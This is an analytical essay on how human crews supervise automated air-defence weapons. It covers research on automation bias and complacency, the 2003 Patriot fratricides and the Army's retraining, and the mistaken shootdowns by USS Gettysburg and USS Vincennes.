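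The 44% in the third row may greatly overstate how often cadets rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues treat it as a measure of *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of sound machine advice, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. They describe the 516 trials they counted as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets completing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce only about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. The 516 therefore seem to include trials in which cadets already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

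Kahn and colleagues also found that cadets switched their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Among comparable members of the public, the description made almost no difference. The researchers reasonably regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. But when a weapon is fielded, its crew learns that it has passed its tests, and that assurance alone could make well-trained people less inclined to override it. This is harmful only if the tests didn't cover the conditions the crew will meet, because the crew will then be less vigilant on the basis of results that don't apply.

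### Why overrides can increase

Operators may also come to trust a machine too little. Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance *misuse* and the neglect of useful automation *disuse*. False alarms often lead to disuse, and a system can produce many of them even when it is accurate by ordinary standards.

Suppose a drone detector assesses 10,000 objects, of which 50 are hostile drones and the rest are birds, friendly drones and clutter. It raises an alarm for 98% of the hostile drones and 5% of everything else. That gives 49 correct alarms and about 498 false ones, so about ten of every eleven alarms are false. If each alarm proposes a target, the crew should reject most of them, so a high override rate is a sign that the operators are doing their job.

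After a few hundred false alarms, though, the crew may start to reject alarms without looking. An operator who rejected every alarm would be right ten times out of eleven. They would catch every false alarm but let through all 49 hostile drones the machine had found, a false override rate of 100%.

A visible failure can have a similar effect. Earlier research cited by Horowitz and Kahn found that people distrust a system more after it has failed, even if it is normally highly reliable. In experiments published in 2003 by the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, students searched photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable version unless the experimenters explained why it might err. The explanation restored trust and increased reliance, even when the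 aid was too unreliable to justify it. A convincing briefing after an accident could therefore bring a weapon's override rate back down before engineers have fixed the fault.

The 1992 experiment shows what may happen when automation fails completely. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the software's fault detection and changed nothing else, so participants had to catch all 16 malfunctions per block themselves. People who had worked with constant software became better at catching malfunctions, but still did worse than those who had worked with changing software. Interventions would have risen sharply in both groups because there was much more to correct, and anyone counting only interventions could have mistaken the rise for a full recovery of attention.

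Operators who severely distrust an automated function may not override it, because they have turned it off or stopped consulting it and so have no decisions to reverse. A log might then show a burst of overrides followed by none. A reviewer would need to know how long the function was switched on to tell whether operators had stopped using it or were satisfied with it.

### When checking less is the right choice

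Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that many complacency experiments don't show complacency. Attention is limited, so an operator with several tasks should spend little of it on a machine that rarely fails. Even an operator who divided attention perfectly would miss some failures. To show that operators are complacent, a researcher must establish how often they should have checked the machine and then show that they checked it less often.

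In the 1992 experiment, a malfunction stayed on the gauges for ten seconds if the participant missed it. Someone who glanced at the gauges briefly every 20 seconds would catch about half of the malfunctions. Whether that is often enough depends on how much more frequent glances would have hurt the steering and fuel tasks, which the experimenters had told participants to concentrate on.

Moray's point can be put as a rule. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the chance that a check reveals an error, *C* the cost of an uncaught error and *k* the cost of a check, including whatever the operator neglects in the meantime. A check is worthwhile if:

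*edC* > *k*

Suppose a check takes one unit of effort and reveals 80% of errors, and an uncaught error does 50 units of harm. When the machine errs 10% of the time, each check prevents four units of harm on average, so checking is well worth the effort. If the machine improves and errs only 1% of the time, a check prevents just 0.4 units, so a sensible operator stops checking. The catch rate then drops to zero, even though the operator hasn't become careless.

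The rule gives a different result when an error could kill an allied pilot. With *C* at 1,000 units, a check at a 1% error rate saves eight units on average, and checking remains worthwhile until the machine errs less than once in 800 decisions. Moray's objection therefore weakens as the harm from an error grows, provided that operators have time to check and know roughly how often the machine is wrong. They may not know this, because operators who rarely check also rarely discover errors, and can come to believe that there are none.

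Complacency researchers have two answers, one of which is partial and comes from comparing constant with changing software. If people had matched their attention to the machine's error rate, those whose software missed seven malfunctions in 16 should have watched it more closely than those whose software missed two, yet the two groups' catch rates didn't differ measurably. Moray could reply that the groups were tiny, and that people whose software kept changing had good reason to check it more often.

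Later experiments by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues took the better approach of measuring checking directly. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system with an automated aid, while software logged which readings they opened before accepting a diagnosis. The researchers compared these with the readings needed to confirm it. Many participants checked too few readings. Some opened all the right ones and still accepted a diagnosis that those readings contradicted. Moray's argument doesn't apply to this second group, because they had already made the effort to check. Their mistake fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that automation bias and complacency overlap and both depend on attention, since people can look at evidence without taking it in.

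### From students and cadets to trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn studied members of the public, arguing that there was no reason to expect them to identify aircraft differently from the relatively junior personnel who would do it in service. Their later work counts against that assumption, since cadets were misled by the AI's mistakes less than half as often as comparable civilians. Estimates based on the public may therefore be too pessimistic for military operators.

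Military training may not be the reason for the difference. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools were far more familiar. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and received a small amount of course credit. They also scored 77% in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public. The difference in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for these scores, but they acknowledge that they can't prove training caused it. The results also don't contradict Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that training can't prevent automation bias, because the cadets still followed some wrong advice.

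The exercise also leaves out much of what a crew does. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the exercise measured how readily people abandon a judgement they have already made when an AI disagrees. An operator who sees the machine's classification first may never form an independent one. The exercise also couldn't measure omission errors, which are the main danger when a person supervises a weapon that fires unless stopped. Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish, whereas complacency in the 1993 experiments emerged after about 20 minutes.

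Research on people supervising real machines is less uniform. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled studies of cars that steer and brake while the driver watches. They describe earlier findings as mixed, with only some studies finding that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the 18 pooled experiments on degrees of automation reasonably selected, but they question whether such data can predict performance in any fairly complex system, because they think simple and complex systems are fundamentally different. They would rather build knowledge from observations of complex work.

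For weapons, the laboratory results are best treated as evidence of what can go wrong and under which conditions. They suggest that operators will check less when a machine performs consistently and they have other tasks to do. Horowitz and Kahn also note that an organisational habit of defaulting to automatic settings contributed to the Patriot accidents of 2003. But planners can't apply the laboratory catch rates to a real crew. Even at its most reliable, the software in the 1992 experiment missed 12 malfunctions an hour, so participants regularly saw that it could fail, while a deployed air defence crew may wait months to see a first failure.

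## Patriot from its first fielding to the retraining after 2003

Patriot crews have spent decades supervising an automated weapon through long quiet periods that laboratory sessions cannot reproduce. The US Army first issued the system in January 1984, and the public record since then covers two wars, several inquiries and a series of operational tests.

Hawley is the main source for this history, but he is not neutral. He worked on studies that advised against automatic mode before Patriot entered service, warned about it again in 1992, and took part in the Army's research into what went wrong in 2003. British and American inquiries and news reports provide a check on his account and contradict it in a few places.

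### An automatic mode borrowed from nuclear defence

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot works much like Hawk, the air defence system that preceded it, with somewhat more computer assistance. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the engagement logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, the computer ran most of the battle. This was reasonable for a nuclear war, when hitting the wrong object would have been a minor concern. But Patriot covers lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and the radar's tracks (its running records of each object) are often ambiguous.

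Hawley's main criticism of automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators can influence an engagement. They can halt a shot or abort a missile, but they can do little to change how the computer decides. With more leverage, they might be able, for example, to hold fire on any track that only one radar had seen, while leaving the rest of the defence automatic.

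*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) distinguishes *trading* control to a computer from *sharing* control, in which people and computer handle different parts of the task at the same time. Operators who share control stay involved in the engagement. An operator who switches Patriot to automatic has traded control, and must work out what the machine is doing, often within seconds, before they can sensibly override it.

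While Patriot was in development, some in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of fighting. But the studies that Hawley worked on found the engagement algorithms too *brittle* to use against aircraft, meaning they couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's 1984 guidance against automatic mode matched those findings, but the mode stayed in the system because Safeguard's logic was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

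### How the exception became normal

Starting in 1988, upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for semi-automatic operation. Crews facing Iraqi Scuds in 1991 therefore used automatic mode, which the original guidance had ruled out.

According to Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day*, the first Patriot battery to fire at a supposed Scud launched two missiles at a target that didn't exist, though at the time this looked like the first wartime interception of a ballistic missile. The military and Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, reported success rates of up to 80% in the war, but Congress's auditors later found that Patriot had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, or 9%. These figures come from NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of a 2004 news story.

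The Army nevertheless came home "very full of itself" about Patriot, in Hawley's words, and its confidence turned into complacency and unwarranted trust in automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence and urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training, but did not persuade them. After the 2003 shootdowns, a warrant officer from the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Between 1992 and 2003, the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training.

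The Army also had evidence that the computer made mistakes. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades didn't fully fix the problem, and operator training and procedures didn't account for it. Developers assumed that crews would catch the computer's errors, but the Army never measured how often they did.

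The documented changes are in how the Army used Patriot and prepared its crews. Automatic mode, once forbidden, became the usual way to fight ballistic missiles, and crews had less experience to help them judge when to step in. This evidence does not show that crews overrode the system less often in 2003 than in 1991, because nobody has published an override rate for either year.

### The British Tornado

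At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery shot it down at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew members. The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when the display showed an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions, heading straight for the battery.

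The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the contributory causes that the British inquiry found. One was the computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. They covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them.

IFF also failed to identify the Tornado. Patriot could query an aircraft in Mode 4, which is encrypted, or in Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado didn't reply, most likely because its IFF had lost power without any warning to the crew. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although the Tornado couldn't have replied in Mode 1 either if its whole IFF set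 had lost power.

The battery could also reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, referring to the poor link with headquarters, not automatic mode. It considered that a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

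The Ministry of Defence summary doesn't name the engagement mode, but it describes a crew that had to decide whether to fire. The crew could have overridden the system by declining to shoot, or just by waiting, since Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have looked dangerous to them, because the display showed a missile aimed at them and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that they had fired "in perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports.

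The crew had about one minute to act according to the British inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley's 2007 review. The two sources may be timing different parts of the engagement, but neither explains when its count starts. The difference matters for measuring overrides. A minute is probably long enough to count as a real chance to intervene, at least for a crew with a working link to headquarters. In ten seconds, a crew could do little more than accept or reject what was on the screen.

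### Standby launchers and the US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, units began holding their launchers on standby while leaving Patriot in automatic mode, so ordering the launchers ready could also make them fire. The change gave commanders another chance to review an engagement but did not help crews recognise a false track.

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which draws on Central Command's summary of its investigation, one Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and battalion headquarters labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that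 the missile was real.

According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," wanting them prepared in case they were needed. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either didn't know or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

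The Washington Post says that headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles, which would make the shot deliberate. But Central Command's summary, as quoted by NBC News Clone, is closer to Hawley's version. According to the summary, headquarters ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles were launched, and the proper procedures for obtaining that status were violated. This could describe an order from someone who didn't foresee that the battery would fire.

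The best chance to prevent the launch came while the launchers were still on standby. Headquarters could have questioned the track, or told the batteries to switch to semi-automatic mode before making any launcher ready. After the launch, the only override left was to abort the missiles in flight. The Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. But White's father said the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. In that time the director would have had to realise a launcher had fired, begin to doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and get an abort order through. That supports Hawley's view that the reprimand was unwarranted, and Central Command ultimately said that no disciplinary action was justified. The director had far less time than the officer on watch in the later shootdown by USS Gettysburg, who gave no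 order to stop for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

It is still unclear what the radars detected. Central Command's summary says that the batteries mistook White's aircraft for a missile, but doesn't explain why. Hawley's 2007 review also describes the jet as misclassified. In his 2017 account, however, electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. If that is right, a working IFF might not have helped, because there was no aircraft at the position Patriot was tracking. If interference had affected both radars, the agreement between the two batteries would also have been weaker evidence than it seemed.

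### Two mistakes in 11 engagements

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were fratricides. His 2017 paper describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, but that can't be literally true because the battery that hit the Tornado believed it was firing at an anti-radiation missile.

Other sources count differently. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), a news item about an investigation by the television programme *60 Minutes*, says that Patriot attacked friendly targets on three of the 12 occasions it was used. The extra case is probably an encounter with a US F-16 on 24 March. SpaceNews reports that a Patriot battery locked on to the aircraft, which fired on the battery and damaged its radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also counts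 three fratricide incidents, and describes the third as an American aircraft firing on a Patriot battery. Hawley's figure is therefore the better count of mistaken shots by Patriot.

Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. With two mistakes in 11, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. A true rate of 2.3% would give a one-in-40 chance of two or more mistakes in 11 engagements, and a true rate of 52% would give the same chance of two or fewer. This interval also assumes that the engagements were independent, which they may not have been, because the two mistakes came from crews with the same training, using the same system within 11 days of each other.

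The 18% counts only cases in which Patriot fired, so it also doesn't measure how often crews failed to override the computer. It leaves out every false track that a crew correctly ignored, and there may have been many of these. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, said in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* that crews saw incoming missiles that didn't exist and American aircraft that the system identified as missiles. Since Patriot mistakenly fired at only two aircraft, most such tracks must have ended without a shot, either because crews held their fire or because the tracks disappeared.

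According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot batteries, which gave the batteries millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. In a hypothetical million observations, a computer that misclassified one in 10,000 would make 100 errors, and crews who caught 98 of them would shoot down two aircraft. If the computer made only two errors, crews who caught neither would also shoot down two. The number of shootdowns therefore doesn't measure the crews' vigilance.

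### Technical causes and human ones

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or casualties. The board's explanation of the fratricides starts with equipment. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Data links between Patriot and other air defence systems were also weak, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

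The British inquiry also found that the planners of the return routes to Kuwait hadn't taken enough account of where the Patriot batteries were. A different route might have kept the Tornado out of danger even if the crew that shot it down had done nothing differently. Ivor Caplin, the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, likewise said that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

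These findings weigh against a purely human explanation. A more attentive crew couldn't have repaired the Tornado's IFF or supplied its own missing data link. In the F/A-18 case, every display headquarters could consult may have shown the same missile. On both occasions, much of the evidence that would have exposed the mistake was missing, which limited how much vigilance could help.

The Defense Science Board thought crews had too small a role. Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but in 30 days Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Philip Coyle,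 a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators could probably take a larger part in the decision to fire without slowing it much.

Raytheon's spokesman said the board's report confirmed that Patriot had performed as designed. If so, the design was part of the cause, because the system fired by default and its crews were trained to trust it.

### The Patriot Vigilance project

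In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". He was not exaggerating much. The Army had up to 40 Patriot batteries in the war, and they carried out 11 engagements in 30 days, or roughly one for every 109 days that a battery spent on duty.

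Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry files, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train. Vane was already worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". The researchers agreed that crews had relied on the machine too much, but traced the problem to decisions made years before. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without establishing what the rest was or whether people could do it. Commanders then put inexperienced soldiers in key positions, and the air defence branch taught crews to trust the system without question.

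The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. It concluded that crews with so little training should not be operating such a lethal system. On this view, the crews did what the Army had taught them to do and rewarded them for doing, rather than becoming lazy about checking the computer.

The laboratory's method was suited to explaining how the shootdowns became likely, but it couldn't measure how much each factor contributed. Nobody tested crews on a set of known errors before and after the war to see how many they caught. The research, like the official inquiries, was also open to hindsight bias. Hawley's 1992 warning and the earlier test results partly offset this problem because both came before the shootdowns.

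In October 2004, the researchers recommended that the Army redesign the relationship between operators and automation so that soldiers, not the system, decided whether to fire. They also recommended that the Army reconsider how much expertise a Patriot crew needs.

### The Build 6 training and user test

The Army soon had a chance to try some of these ideas in the limited user test of Post-Deployment Build 6, a software upgrade meant to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. The test also included a new Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, modelled loosely on a warship's combat information centre. The Army no longer thought that two people in a van could run an engagement alone. The new centre was supposed to give decision-makers a better picture of the airspace, if it could do so quickly enough.

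Training for the test ran from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, report that the unit completed its scheduled training events, but that individuals and crews didn't reach the required level of performance. Among other problems, the instruction put too little emphasis on fighting the air battle and gave crews inadequate feedback on their mistakes.

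Hawley wrote in his 2007 review that fratricides like those of 2003, and conditions that could lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network links, were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. He doesn't say how many fratricides there were or how many chances crews had to make them, so the results can't be used to calculate how often crews stopped a mistaken engagement. They do show that an upgrade designed in response to the shootdowns hadn't solved the problem, even when tested by a unit that had just trained for it.

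Even a full count would be hard to interpret. Test staff rewrote many events to work around what the crews couldn't do, which probably made the test easier than originally planned. But the crews were also poorly prepared, and a better-trained unit might have caught more of the system's errors. Hawley calls such an exercise a "hollow test", one that meets the testing requirement but whose results could reflect the machine, the crew or both. Questionnaires don't solve this, because operators new to a system often don't know what they are missing.

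The Army's evaluators concluded that Build 6 demanded more of operators than Army training standards provided, but Hawley's team came under what he describes as enormous pressure to support a conditional release, on the promise that the Army would fix the problems later. The release request mostly ignored the human performance problems. Army procedures made these problems easier to leave out. If a test reveals a hardware fault, the programme manager must produce a plan to correct it, and the evaluator tracks the work. If the fault is in training, the evaluator can inform the responsible commands, but the Army's evaluators believed they had no authority to make them act.

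### New rules and retrained crews

Several changes after the shootdowns restricted Patriot without requiring crews to get better at spotting its errors. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that getting approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. It didn't fire again, and Iraq happened not to launch any more missiles that it needed to stop. Since crews no longer had engagements to override, the absence of further mistakes is no measure of their vigilance.

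A later modification called *Weapon Safe* replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that it has the same effect but requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. With Weapon Safe on, the order to make launchers ready should no longer be enough to fire a missile. It would have done less to protect the Tornado, because the crew that fired on it apparently did decide to shoot. Operators who have learned to trust the system may consent as readily as they once let it fire by itself.

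| Change | What it altered | Evidence that crews caught more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on standby (2003) | Rules | None; the F/A-18 shootdown followed |
| Air Force approval for each shot (2003) | Rules | None; Patriot didn't fire again in the war |
| Weapon Safe | Mode | No published comparison |
| Training crews to question classifications | Operator behaviour | No catch rate published; similar mistakes recurred in later tests |

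Only retraining was aimed directly at how well operators judge the computer's decisions. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and began teaching crews how to query the system about a doubtful classification. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. But as of 2017, the Army hadn't lengthened training substantially.

Hawley and Mares wanted a bigger change in training. People they interviewed described the entry-level certificate for Patriot crews as little more than a "learners permit", because it showed only that a crew could handle situations in which things were as they appeared. Hawley and Mares proposed teaching these basics first and then giving crews ambiguous scenarios with unexpected events. Replaying the Tornado and F/A-18 incidents wouldn't be enough, because the next anomaly would probably be different.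 They also advised against using a scenario more than about three times with the same group, because trainees would start to recognise it. Citing the psychologist Donald Norman, they wrote that becoming even an entry-level expert takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, which is over two years of full-time work. The Army moves many operators to other jobs before they can get that much practice.

Working with the Air Defense School, Hawley's team tried this kind of training with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Experienced operators served as instructors, and trainees practiced repeatedly with detailed feedback. The Armed Forces Journal article reports positive results on every criterion, but gives no figures and doesn't say whether the soldiers caught more misclassifications. Units could later acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method,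 which Hawley thought mattered more. After a later user test, Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, again found that Patriot required more expertise than Army training standards provided.

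## Mistaken shootdowns in which the crew chose to fire

Having a person decide on every shot would prevent mistakes like the Patriot shootdowns only if people reliably recognised friendly and civilian aircraft, and several crews have failed to do so. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, and most press reports blame a fighter pilot.

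In these shootdowns, the equipment may have supplied wrong data, someone may have made a bad decision despite adequate data, or someone may have missed a chance to stop the missile. Each failure needs a different remedy.

### How USS Gettysburg came to fire on American jets

Gettysburg ran air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, were attacking ships with missiles and drones. In December 2025 the Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation, which Air Force Times quotes in detail.

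On 21 December 2024 the carrier launched strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. GMT. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and the strike group reassigned more jets to air defence, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m.

According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the watch was changing in Gettysburg's combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs its weapons, as the jets came back to land. A helicopter landing on the cruiser reduced the ship's radar coverage. The ship's IFF and the radar of the surveillance plane overhead were both malfunctioning. The returning jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown". The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had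 already landed, so they took the jets for Houthi cruise missiles.

Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., Gettysburg fired two SM-2 anti-aircraft missiles. The crew of the first F/A-18 watched one climb and assumed it was chasing a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, just before it hit. The crew of the second jet lit their afterburners and saw the other missile's motor burn out before the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them.

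The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but didn't fire, and nobody has publicly explained why. An operator may have recognised the mistake, an order to stop may finally have arrived, or the system may have blocked the shot. If an operator stopped the shot, this was the only mistake the crew caught in time that night, and other crews could learn from how they caught it.

### Faulty data on the cruiser

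TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of IFF faults, which includes out-of-date replies on the screen and missing replies in Mode 5, the encrypted code that succeeded Mode 4. The faults were intermittent. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who had just come on watch didn't know about the malfunction.

The investigation lists the "deficient condition" of the ship's IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failure contributed to it. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships "across the board", and another said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

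Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, had given a more specific account in early 2025 in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Citing people with knowledge of parts of the incident, Eyer wrote that the Navy had delivered Aegis software with faults it hadn't disclosed to the ship. He said these faults delayed Mode 5 replies, the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and identifications based on an aircraft's radar emissions. The investigators later also found problems with IFF and Link 16 position reports, which supports much of his account.

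Eyer also describes a safeguard that lets Aegis override a crew's mistaken decision to fire. Before any missile launch, Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query, and it won't let the crew fire at an aircraft that returns a valid reply. But if a software fault delays the reply, the safeguard fails, and the crew may take the lack of a reply as further evidence that the target is hostile.

### Sailors who knew the jet was friendly

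The investigation found that, despite the faults, sailors on watch across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes this finding and the verdict that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

By Eyer's account, at least three people correctly identified the jet as friendly. One operator on Gettysburg received a valid Mode 5 reply from it before the ship cut its radar coverage for the helicopter. Another recognised the jet by its radar emissions, but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the software. Someone on the carrier said over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but didn't persist. These details also come from unnamed sources, though they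 fit TWZ's report that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard.

Catching an error on a ship therefore takes more than one alert operator. Somebody has to notice the error, the warning has to reach a person who can stop the shot, and that person has to act in time. Suppose these steps succeed 80%, 50% and 50% of the time, each figure assuming that the step before it worked. The crew's catch rate is then:

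0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2

An evaluator who tested only whether operators could spot planted errors would report that they caught 80%, but the crew would stop only 20% of mistaken shots. More vigilant operators could raise that share to 25% at most. Getting every warning through to the captain would double it to 40%.

The Navy put much of the blame on those later steps. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning sailors didn't speak up insistently enough to stop a superior's mistake. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators that they had just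 moved down a list, with no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes on 21 December, and its watch team didn't understand when the jets would return.

The Maritime Executive's *USN Incident Reports on Truman's Deployment Cite Preventable Errors* (2025) says the investigation found that people relied too much on technology instead of judgement. This resembles automation bias, but the sailors trusted the equipment's condition. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. A crew told about the faults might have treated "unknown" as a reason to use the radio.

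### Five minutes without an order to stop

The admiral commanding a strike group supervises its ships through what the Navy calls *command by negation*. A ship's captain running air defence may act without asking, but the admiral or the admiral's battle watch captain can countermand any action. They supervise the ship's captain in the same way that an on-the-loop operator supervises a machine.

Air Force Times reports that the strike group's staff got their first sign of trouble at 11:25 p.m., when their lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track they had thought was a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

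Much of that time came too late to help either jet, because the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. Staff who learned of the first shot as it happened probably couldn't have saved the first jet, but they had up to a minute to prevent the second launch and a few more seconds to call for an abort while that missile was in flight. So the investigators found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. The remaining minutes mattered mainly for the third jet and any others still in the air.

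None of the published accounts credits an operator with aborting the second missile. The Washington Times says that it "deactivated before impact", which could suggest an abort, but the aircrew reported seeing its motor burn out and the missile explode in the water. Business Insider mentions a similar escape from February 2024, when a German warship mistakenly fired on an American MQ-9 drone. The missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

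An order to Gettysburg to cease fire wouldn't have counted as an override, because the captain, not a machine, had decided to fire. A cruiser could therefore have a normal override rate on the night it shot down a friendly jet. Reviewers who want to know how well a ship catches mistakes need a separate record of human firing decisions and of who tried to stop them.

### USS Vincennes and the climbing airliner

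Most of the data on USS Vincennes was correct, unlike on Gettysburg, where poor data and poor judgement combined. On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew said with what Aegis recorded. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian IFF code, but crew members had told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they saw.

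The equipment made some of these mistakes easier to make. One operator reported a military IFF code, probably because the query was still aimed at the airport and had picked up a different aircraft on the ground there. Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but the ship's large displays didn't show it, so to tell a climb from a descent, operators had to compare successive numbers on a small readout during a gun battle.

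The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, which was long enough for someone to read the altitude again. After launch, the missiles took about 20 seconds to reach the airliner, which left little realistic chance to abort.

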